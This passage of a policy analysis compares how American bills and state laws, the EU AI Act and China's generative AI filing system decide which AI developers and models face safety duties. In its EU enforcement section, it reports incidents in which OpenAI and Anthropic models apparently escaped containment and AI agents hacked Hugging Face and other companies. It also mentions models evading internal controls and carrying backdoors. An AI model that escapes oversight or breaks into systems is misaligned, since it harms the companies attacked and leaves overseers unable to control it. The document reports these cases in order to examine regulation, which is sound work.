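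On July 23, Obernolte introduced a revised and narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It removed the revenue floor from the lowest tier and moved it up to the next one, where it added a spending test. All of these texts now use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, but their size tests differ:

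| | Lowest tier | Large tier | Very large tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No size test | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | No such tier |
| New York's 2025 text | No such tier | More than $100 million in total compute cost for frontier models | No such tier |
| June 2026 draft | More than $50 million in revenue | More than $500 million in revenue | No such tier |
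| FRONTIER Act | No size test | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the spending as amounts paid or incurred for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. The money counts whether the company records it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years. As in the states, affiliates count too.

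Because the amounts are totals for three years, the lower revenue figure averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the states' figure. A company's tier under the bill depends mostly on its spending. A company that has $600 million in annual revenue and spends $200 million of it on AI development counts as large in California but would be in the bill's lowest tier. One that has $100 million in annual revenue and spends $1 billion a year on AI development is in California's lower tier, but the bill would treat it as large after about a year.

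The bill would also cover growing companies sooner, because developers would apply the test on the first day of every month instead of waiting for a new calendar year. Once the law had been in force for a year, a company that became large would have 90 days to publish its framework.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act describes each tier's duties. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also write a safety framework, register with the Department of Commerce and undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow the framework. For very large developers, a licensed outside organization would continuously assess whether the framework is good enough and could see unredacted documents at any time.

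The department's emergency power would let it suspend work on a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the developer's size. It seems sensible to let routine paperwork, but not emergency powers, depend on what a company can afford, because an imminent danger is equally serious if a poor company causes it.

The bill's definition of an affiliate could cause trouble. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", while California's definition includes both direct and indirect control. Read literally, the bill's definition leaves out a parent company that owns its AI laboratory directly, although the drafters almost certainly did not intend this.

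The other problem is that the official in charge may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but may not lower them. The bill requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting the thresholds, but those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

Congress had not acted on the bill by mid-September. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic supporter, had pushed for a committee session that month and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But on September 16, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a date for a vote on the bipartisan proposal and said it might not come until the next year (Mark 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee that summer, but none had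 reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

For now, the states' revenue tests are the only size tests with legal force. If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would override the closely related parts of all three state laws, and its spending test would largely replace their revenue tests. If it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

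### How well size tests do their job

The usual reason for a size test is to protect small companies. The Office of Rep. Obernolte argues in a statement that tying coverage to large AI investments lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. California's legislature had the same aim but was less confident that exempting smaller companies would remain safe. It acknowledged in its findings that their models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

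At present the compute threshold exempts most small companies because they cannot afford a training run large enough to cross it. The revenue test therefore relieves only the few that can. But if the price of compute fell by 30 percent a year, a training run that costs $112 million today would cost about $19 million in five years. Many more companies could then train a frontier model, and some would struggle to pay for a yearly audit.

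A size test would also matter more if legislators lowered the compute threshold. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $11 million. Anthropic's proposal to apply the 10^25 threshold only to large developers would cover more of the strongest models without adding duties for a 20-person start-up. This is probably the best argument for a size test, but it depends on the test identifying the companies with the most resources.

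Revenue is a poor measure of the resources of a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Such a laboratory may have raised billions of dollars and hired hundreds of researchers, but it stays in the lower tier in all three states. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, predicts that the new spending test will catch laboratories with modest revenue and enormous spending. It gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's start-up, which was last reported to be worth $32 billion.

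However, a developer must meet both a spending test and a revenue test to leave the bill's lowest tier. A laboratory that spends $5 billion and earns nothing would stay there and would not need a framework, audit or registration. The result might depend on whether interest counts as gross revenue, which the bill does not define. If it counts, $1 billion in the bank at 4 percent would bring in $120 million over three years, enough to pass the $50 million floor. Dropping the revenue condition from the large tier would be simpler. It's hard to see whom that condition protects, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years can afford an auditor.

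The laws are even less clear about a developer with government backing. If a government owns the laboratory, California's definition of an affiliate, read literally, could include every other company the government controls. A state oil company's revenue might then make the laboratory a large developer. A government that only gives the laboratory grants or free time on a public supercomputer probably isn't an affiliate. The laboratory could then have little revenue in the ordinary sense, and the free computer time would not be an amount it had "paid or incurred" under the FRONTIER Act. It could therefore train a model as large as any company's without legally counting as a large developer.

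A cheap distilled model falls outside these laws for a different reason. Every current American size test applies only after a model has crossed the compute threshold, so size can reduce a developer's duties but never bring in a model that the compute test missed. A company with $100 billion in revenue has no frontier duties if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations. To cover such models, a law needs another way to identify the model itself. A Senate text published in July by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) tries to do this by defining a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. The definition has no compute figure or size test, so a developer could not apply it with confidence before training.

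Size tests are easier to check. Under California's law, the Department of Technology must favor definitions that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Revenue for the previous year is a single figure that every company already calculates and that listed companies publish. Spending on AI development is harder to determine. A company might spend $3 billion on data centers used both to train models and to serve customers. If it attributes 30 percent of that to development, the total is $900 million, which is below the FRONTIER Act's threshold for large developers. At 40 percent, the total is $1.2 billion, which is above the threshold, and an outsider could not tell which share is right.

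Even so, spending is closer than revenue to what the laws are meant to measure. California's department must recommend changes so that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. That instruction doesn't limit the department to revenue, so it could recommend that the legislature also count money raised or spent.

### Regulating companies instead of models

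Some of these problems arise because company size is used only to supplement a test of the company's models. A law could instead start with the company, covering any developer that spends more than a certain amount on advanced AI. The law's duties would then apply to everything that company develops, regardless of how much compute each model used.

The current state laws place their duties on companies but still tie them to particular models. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained a frontier model, but its safety framework, release reports and incident reports have to cover only its frontier models. A company can therefore be a large frontier developer because of one enormous model and have no such duties for a more efficient one that is just as capable. This gap matters because Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26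 operations.

A company-based law would close that gap. It would also end many disputes about counting compute, such as whether generating synthetic data counts and which company did the second stage of training. Much of a safety framework also concerns the organization more than any one model. For instance, the risk that unreleased weights are stolen and the company's ability to notice that a model used internally has evaded its controls both depend on how well the company protects its computers and screens its staff.

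California already takes this approach in one place, its employee protections, which refer to catastrophic risks from a frontier developer's foundation models, not only its frontier models. The law therefore protects a safety researcher at such a company who reports a danger from a model trained with only 5 × 10^25 operations.

The main objection is that a company's size does not show how dangerous its models are. A small team that had a good new training method, or that trained its model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), could produce something hazardous for a few million dollars. A law that covered only large companies would not apply to such models, which would become more common as methods improve. Defenders of company-based tests can reply that the largest spenders will usually reach a new dangerous capability first, which gives governments time to prepare before smaller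 developers catch up. That is plausible, but the time may be short if distillation works well, and there would be none if a small developer reached the capability first.

Another objection is that a test based on size alone would cover too many companies. A carmaker could spend $1 billion on self-driving software, and an online retailer could spend as much on recommending products, without building a general-purpose model. The law would therefore have to specify what kind of AI spending counts, and limiting it to frontier AI would again require defining which models are frontier. That definition could be looser, though, because it would only have to distinguish a leading AI laboratory from a carmaker, not a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations from one trained with 1.1 × 10^26.

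Company-based duties also leave a gap when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then modify the model, and those who do may fall far below the law's size thresholds. In that case, a regulator would need some power over the model itself.

These objections count against replacing model tests altogether, but not against company-wide duties for security, internal use and employee protection, where the company's practices matter most. A spending test without a revenue condition would suit those duties well, and it would cover a laboratory that sells nothing. It would still miss a dangerous model from a small developer. No American state expressly allows its regulator to bring such a model under the law individually, as the European Commission can.

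## Designation and rebuttal in the European Union

The European Commission can put a model in the AI Act's top category even if its developer used relatively little compute, and it can exclude a model that crossed the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. It has both powers because the legal test is how capable a model is, and crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that the model is capable enough.

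### What Article 51 tests

The European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces the wording in force on July 27, 2026. Under that wording, a general-purpose AI model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

The act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, so the required level rises as those models improve. The European Commission confirms in its guidelines that this level is not fixed. A model that ranked among the best in 2024 could fall well short of it in 2027 without changing.

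Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" to evaluate capabilities, including benchmarks, but names none. The Commission can use delegated acts to add benchmarks and to revise the criteria for designating individual models. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document from early 2026 gave those designation criteria low priority. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that a review of the compute threshold was among the year's priorities. For now, compute is the only figure in Article 51 that a provider can check its model against.

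Article 51 presumes that models above 10^25 training operations have high-impact capabilities, but not that models below that threshold lack them. Under a literal reading, a model that matches the best ones with 8 × 10^24 operations is already in the systemic-risk category, and its provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The Commission applies the act more narrowly. In its published answers to common questions, it says it does not expect providers below the threshold to notify it or meet the safety duties unless it has designated their model. However, only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the act.

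### From forecast to decision

Suppose a company plans to train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The company knows this before training starts, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks. It gives its estimate to two significant figures and explains its method.

A company that thinks its model should be exempt can send its arguments with the notification, but it bears the burden of proof. According to the European Commission, it can argue that the model will not match the most advanced ones, or that the model will match them but still poses no systemic risk. The company will rarely be able to show the second, because the Commission does not count safeguards, which it sees as managing the risk rather than removing it.

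To show that a model's capabilities fall short, a provider should submit what it knows about them, including benchmark results. A model that has not been trained has no results, so the Commission also accepts forecasts. These can come from scaling analyses, which use the performance of smaller models to predict that of a larger one. The Commission strongly advises providers to add any other information relevant to capability, such as the model's architecture, the size and preparation of its training data, the training techniques, the tools it will use and how much text it can process at once.

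A company may have to notify the European Commission months before it can test the finished model, but the Commission has said that it may consider results that arrive after the notification. If the evidence is uncertain, the Commission can also set conditions for a later reassessment in its decision.

The Commission accepts the argument about capabilities only if the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The company in this example has a fairly good case on that point, because its model is barely over the threshold and Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok 4 is about 40 times higher than the model's. A developer that used 2 × 10^26 operations would need much stronger evidence. However, test results ought to matter more than this comparison.

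Before rejecting the arguments, the European Commission must send the company a draft of its decision and let it respond. The Commission's text of Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. The company's duties apply from the moment the model meets the legal condition, so even a company that expects to win must assess and reduce systemic risks while it waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end on the day it informs the company.

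The Commission can later reverse an exemption if the facts behind it change substantially, or if the company's original information was seriously incomplete or misleading. Suppose the company uses another 3 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, and the model becomes much better at writing software. The Commission regards this as the same model, but the company must notify the Commission again because of this change.

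The procedure is less clear for a model that qualified when it was new but has since fallen behind. The guidelines compare a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. Article 52 gives providers a right to request reassessment later, but only for models that the Commission designated under the criteria in Annex XIII. Providers whose models qualified through compute have no express right to reassessment, even when newer models are far more advanced. The Commission's willingness to consider new information might help these providers, but it does not commit the Commission to removing older models from the category.

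### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from its scientific panel. The panel consists of 60 independent AI experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notice. It then treats the provider's duties as having applied since the model first qualified, and it may fine the provider. If the Commission uses Annex XIII to designate a model that was never above the threshold, the duties start when the provider learns of the decision.

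Prighter's *Annex XIII* and artificialintelligenceact.eu list the seven criteria in Annex XIII. The table applies them to a distilled model like the one in the section on training computation, which has 30 billion parameters and took about 4.4 × 10^24 operations to train. We assume that it performs almost as well as the best models on tests.

| Annex XIII criterion | Effect on the case for designating the distilled model |
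|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Weakens it, since leading models can be far larger |
| Quality or size of the data set | Mixed, because two trillion tokens is modest but a stronger model wrote them |
| Training compute, or a combination of signs such as cost, time and energy use | Weakens it, since the total is under half the threshold |
| Types of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences | Little effect if the model handles only text |
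| Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Strengthens it |
| Reach in the EU market, which the act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users | Strengthens it if the model sells well |
| Number of registered end-users | Strengthens it if the model is popular |

The annex does not weight its criteria or set a passing score, and Recital 111, in the act's preamble, calls for an overall assessment of them. The distilled model would probably qualify, if at all, on its test results, though the European Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The act permits the Commission to designate a model but does not require it to, so even a model that clearly meets the criteria might stay outside the category.

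Having 10,000 business users creates a presumption that a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, not that it carries systemic risk. An ordinary office assistant could have that many business customers and still be far from the frontier. It is debatable whether reach alone could justify designation. Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities "or an impact", which suggests that it could. But the act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and a provider contesting a designation would surely point to that.

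Counting registered users also works badly for models with openly released weights. People can download, copy and run such a model on their own computers without registering with the developer, so a widely used open model could have few registered users.

Designation is also limited to general-purpose models. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but a model that can only design proteins would probably lack the generality the act requires, in which case the Commission could not designate it, however dangerous it was. President Biden's revoked order covered such models through a separate, lower compute threshold.

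The Commission also has to find out that a model deserves attention. Providers of general-purpose models below the threshold must generally keep technical documentation and hand it over on request, but providers of openly licensed models can be exempt. The Commission may therefore know least about models that anyone can modify. It can also get information through a reporting tool it has opened for whistleblowers and a channel where companies that build on general-purpose models can report suspected violations by the providers.

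After a designation under Annex XIII, the provider must wait six months before it can request a reassessment, and it must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission designated a model on March 1, 2027, its provider could request a reassessment on September 1. If the Commission confirmed the designation on December 1, the provider would have to wait until June 2028 to ask again. By then the model could be well behind the frontier, which might be a good reason for lifting the designation.

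### What the Commission has done so far

As of early December 2026, there was no public record of the Commission designating a model under the AI Act or accepting a provider's arguments for an exemption. It also did not appear to have published the regularly updated list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires. The category may still contain models, because a model above the threshold enters it without a Commission decision. Some providers may also have asked for exemptions in private.

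In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). That status does not determine whether the models behind ChatGPT carry systemic risk under the AI Act.

The Commission has used its new enforcement powers to examine providers' conduct. It says its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, prefers to start with technical discussions and to use formal powers where those are not enough. On August 24, three weeks after the enforcement powers began, the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have checked by then whether their models met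 the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The European Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped containment. The scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June, contributed questions. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the companies had to describe every such breach, whether it affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. The announcement does not mention any qualified alert. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc,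 2026) reports that by December 6 the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month. The incidents involved AI agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other companies.

Whether the act covers these cases depends on more than compute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes doubts about whether it covers models that escape from a testing environment, since the exclusion for models in research or development might apply. But if a company had already released an earlier version from the same pretraining run, the European Commission, which treats both versions as one model, could argue that the act also covered the version in testing. The Commission also regards internal use as placing a model on the market if that use affects people's rights in the EU, which might include cases where a model breaks into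 a European company's systems.

### Flexibility and predictability

Apart from the counting disputes described earlier, a developer in California, New York or Illinois can work out its own duties by adding up its operations and checking its revenue. The result stands even when it makes little sense. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if its performance is disappointing, and its developer has no right of rebuttal. State officials also cannot add a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which falls outside the definition, even if it is excellent.

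California's legislature considered letting the attorney general propose adding smaller developers, but dropped the idea. This would have been closer to the EU's approach but still weaker than designation, because the Commission can decide a case itself. California still has a yearly review of the definitions, which can lead to a new general rule but not to a decision about one model.

The best argument for the EU's discretion is that the compute threshold misses some capable models and captures some weak ones, and that these errors become more common as training methods improve. Lowering the threshold far enough to capture the distilled model at 4.4 × 10^24 operations would also capture many unremarkable models. The Commission can instead designate that model individually, and it can use the rebuttal process to exempt a large model that proves weak.

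Because the Commission has this discretion, companies below the threshold cannot be sure that their models will not be designated. A start-up with a good small model does not know which test score would attract the Commission's attention, and the criteria may change. Discretion also invites lobbying, and suspicion of political motives if the Commission designates a foreign company's model but not a similar European one.

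Designation under Annex XIII does not make a company liable for having missed the safety duties earlier, which limits the uncertainty. The lack of a transition period in Article 52 is a harder problem, because a start-up with no process for assessing systemic risk could be in breach on the day it receives the decision. Allowing a few months to comply would remove much of the unfairness, although the Commission would need a way to shorten that period for an urgent danger.

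On balance, the power seems worth having as a supplement to the threshold, but it can't correct mistakes if it isn't used. No designations or exemptions have been made public, so the EU's system has so far worked much like the American one with a lower threshold. Publishing benchmarks and issuing a few reasoned decisions would make the system more predictable while keeping it flexible.

The same discretion makes EU classifications hard to reproduce abroad. A foreign regulator that knew only a model's training compute would include the company's model at 1.2 × 10^25 operations even if the Commission had exempted it, and would leave out the distilled model even if the Commission had designated it. Counting compute more precisely would not help, because the classification depends on confidential test results, how good the best models were at the time and the Commission's judgment.

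A current public list would solve most of this, since the foreign regulator could look the model up, though it might still have trouble matching the list to products. Providers often give a new name to a model that they have only trained further, and the European Commission acknowledges that outsiders may need unpublished details of the training to tell whether a release is a new model. Those details can also affect when the duties apply, because a release in late 2026 that is derived from a model already on the EU market before August 2, 2025, may not have to comply until August 2027.

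## China: registration of services offered to the public

In China, whether a company must file with the authorities depends on what service it offers and to whom, not on how much compute it used for training. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), the country's internet regulator, runs the system with several ministries. It developed the basic rules for social media and recommendation feeds, then extended them to generative AI in 2023.

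### Which services must file

The Interim Measures, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A provider can be a company or an individual, according to the English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures cover models offered through a programming interface (API) as well as those offered through a chat window.

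All these providers have general duties, such as labeling generated images and handling complaints. A provider must also carry out a security assessment and file if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

The CAC had defined almost the same phrase in 2018, in rules that Creemers (2018) translated in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China*. The definition lists services such as forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming and "information sharing", then adds any other internet service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or could incite them to take particular actions.

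A chatbot that millions of people consult about a protest or a bank failure could influence what they do next, even though, unlike a forum, it answers them one at a time. The definition also has no minimum number of users, so a cautious provider will assume that its chatbot qualifies.

The provider is the first to apply the test, because the 2018 rules make it responsible for starting the assessment and for the result. Local internet authorities and the police can also order an assessment in writing. If a provider refuses, they can inspect it and announce publicly that its service carries security risks.

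In practice the system covers much more than chatbots. In September and October 2026, providers completed filings for three services that run on mobile phones and one that imitates human interaction, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple completed a filing in November that extended Apple Intelligence, its set of built-in AI features, to tablets and laptops. These filings suggest that few consumer products can count on being exempt, though they don't prove that the CAC would have required each one, because a company may file just to be safe.

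### How a filing works

Suppose a start-up in Shanghai trains a chatbot with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text and wants to offer it to the public. By the formula used earlier, the training took about 1.8 × 10^21 operations. That is less than a fiftieth of the EU's lower figure of 10^23, so the EU would probably not even count the model as general-purpose.

The start-up begins with a security assessment, which it can do itself or hire another company to do. Under the 2018 rules, it has to examine whether it has enough staff to check content, verifies users' real identities, keeps records of their activity, and can assist the police and state security agencies. It must submit a report on the assessment to the local internet authority and the police before launch. Officials review the written report and can inspect the company. If the risks look serious, provincial or national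 authorities bring in experts.

For generative AI, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 adds much more detailed tests. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and was developed from a 2024 technical document that providers already used for safety assessments. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from Georgetown University's research center CSET, provides an English translation of the standard, and AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces the 2024 document.

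The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the political system, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy
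- two failures of accuracy or reliability, which matter mainly for services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance

The start-up has to check its training data against the first four groups. Before collecting data from a source such as a website, it inspects a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful, it may not use that source. It checks again after collecting the data, and then filters everything that remains. In the final assessment, people examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must be acceptable.

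Next come tests of the model's answers:

| What the test measures | Smallest permitted question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent acceptable in each check |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95 percent |
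| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at most 5 percent |

With the smallest samples allowed, the chatbot could still pass after giving 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and answering 15 of the 300 questions it should have refused.

The last test prevents a developer from passing the others by making its model refuse everything that sounds political. The questions that a general-purpose chatbot should answer must include some about China's political system, history, beliefs and national heroes. The model has to answer nearly all these questions while keeping its answers within the limits.

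The company must update its question banks at least monthly and its library of at least 10,000 banned keywords at least weekly. After an important update to the model, it must reassess the model's safety.

The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not mandatory. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing and registration, so a provider that ignored it would probably have trouble filing or registering its service. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

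The start-up files through the local internet authority, and the national CAC completes the filing. The CAC publishes updated lists of filed services. Once the chatbot is online, the start-up must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page.

### Notification or permission

The legal timetable is less clear than these steps suggest. The Interim Measures refer to the filing procedure in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). Under those rules, a provider must file within 10 working days after its service starts. If the documents are complete, the authorities must accept the filing within 30 working days and publish it.

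For a public chatbot, filing seems to work more like a permit than the notification its name implies. The CAC now runs a separate filing process for generative AI services under the 2023 measures, which set no deadline for the CAC's decision. The security report is also due before launch. Companies have complained about having to complete too many procedures before releasing a product, according to the business magazine Caixin (财新网, *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界*, 2026).

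Under the 2022 rules, a provider that fails to file and refuses to correct the problem faces a fine of only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). The authorities' power to suspend a service matters far more to most companies. 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that the authorities took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI. That total covers many kinds of violation, so it does not show how often they act against companies for failing to file.

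### Filing a model and registering an application

A company that builds on someone else's model can often use a simpler procedure. Suppose a travel agency adds an assistant to its app, and the assistant sends each question to the start-up's filed chatbot through an API. The agency registers the assistant with the local internet authority and doesn't need its own national filing.

| | Filing | Registration |
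|---|---|---|
| Covers | A generative AI service that does not simply call a filed model | An application or function that directly calls a filed model, through an API or otherwise |
| Completed with | The national CAC, through its local office | The local office |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| Total on August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| Total on October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026, companies completed 497 filings and 520 registrations, compared with 446 and 330 in all of 2025. Registrations are now growing faster than filings, as one would expect when more businesses build products on existing models. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for 2025, 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for August, and the 国家网信办 notice of November 20 gives the newest.

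Filings are concentrated in a few places. Beijing had more than 200 at the start of 2026, about 30 percent of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

The total of 1,245 filings is about 40 times the number of models that Epoch AI had found above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by mid-2025. The comparison is inexact because the filings are for services rather than models, and a company can file several. Still, the list of filings is too long to serve as a list of frontier models.

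The applicable procedure is less clear when a company modifies a filed model. If the travel agency trained the chatbot further on its own data and ran the new version itself, it would no longer be directly calling the model that the start-up filed. It would probably need its own filing, even if the extra training took very little compute. The EU's one-third rule would place no obligations on a company that did so little training. The Chinese approach makes sense if the aim is to control a service's answers, because a little fine-tuning can change them a great deal.

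### What falls outside

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If a laboratory trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and only its own researchers use it, the laboratory does not have to file anything under the measures. A start-up in Shanghai that offers a chatbot to the public must file, even if training the chatbot took less than 1/250,000 of that compute.

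The exemption also covers models that a Chinese company offers only abroad. It probably covers a model that a developer supplies to a single bank for its employees, since neither company is offering the model to the public. Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information can still apply in these cases.

The measures are harder to apply to models with openly released weights. They define a provider as someone who uses the technology to provide a service, so a company that runs such a model for the public must file, but the developer that posted the weights for download may not have to. Separate rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, could close part of this gap. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), those rules require algorithm filings from companies that provide technical support for deep synthesis services as well as from those that run them, if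 the public-opinion test is met.

The rules cover foreign companies that serve users in mainland China from abroad. If a company's service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies use "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking access.

A developer can train a model and use it internally for a year before offering it to the public, and during that time the CAC learns nothing about it from the filing system. Officials may well hear about important projects in other ways, but the filing system has no equivalent of the EU's early notification.

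### Frontier risk in other Chinese texts

Chinese policy documents discuss the dangers that motivated the European and American laws. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies published under the CAC's guidance in September 2025, warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. The framework proposes grading risks by the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. It is guidance, not law, and gives no compute figure.

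Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026, added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not define a class of frontier models or give their developers specific duties.

China still had no national law devoted to AI in early November 2026, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On November 3, an official at the country's main planning agency promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The justice minister had made a similar promise about AI legislation earlier in the year. A comprehensive law would have more authority than the Interim Measures, which are only a departmental rule, as 钟 (2026) notes in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, an article in the state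 prosecutors' newspaper.

Legal scholars have also drafted AI laws, which have no legal force. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists a draft Chinese AI law among the texts that tie extra scrutiny to training compute. This is probably one of the scholars' drafts, since the government had not published one at that point. So a compute threshold has at least entered the Chinese debate.

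Zhejiang University released a newer draft, with 99 articles, on September 24, 2026, according to 红星新闻's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (2026). Scholars interviewed by 财新网 said it responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, pre-launch procedures and the burden on small firms. If lawmakers accept those complaints, they could make filing easier for small services, whether or not they add duties for the largest models.

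### Content control or a basis for frontier rules

The filing system can look like censorship with some technical tests attached, and its history supports that reading. Creemers wrote in 2018 that the government's idea of cybersecurity included the danger that online services would destabilize public opinion or help people mobilize. China Media Project, which studies the Chinese media, similarly attributed that year's rules to the leadership's wish to prepare for shocks from new technologies.

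The national standard has similar priorities. A provider needs at least 50 test questions for each of the 17 risks concerning political or other prohibited content and discrimination, but only 20 for each of the others. None of the 31 risks specifically concerns help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or an AI system escaping control. An assessor could fit some of these under "endangering national security", but the standard does not require questions about them.

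The pass marks would also be much too low for such dangers. A provider can correct a chatbot that gives offensive answers to one test question in ten and apologize, but a model that gave working instructions for a pathogen that often would be extremely dangerous, because a user could keep asking. Question-and-answer tests also can't show whether an AI agent could break into a network on its own.

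The system is still relevant to frontier safety. China already requires a broad range of developers to test their models before release, keep records and test again after important updates. Under the standard, providers should also check their models for hidden backdoors and monitor for malicious inputs. Under the Interim Measures, officials inspecting a provider can require it to explain its training data and algorithms and to give the officials technical help. New York and California do not require comparable testing against a government standard before release.

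If researchers found a dangerous flaw in a filed model, the CAC could also use the public registration lists and the displayed model names to find many of the products that depend on it.

Officials could add some frontier tests without waiting for an AI law. The standards committee could add a 32nd risk, such as substantial help with making a weapon, and require a much higher pass mark for it. The committee has already revised the requirements once, and CSET notes that the final standard is much more detailed than an earlier draft. Under the Interim Measures, ministries must also write rules that differ by the type and grade of service.

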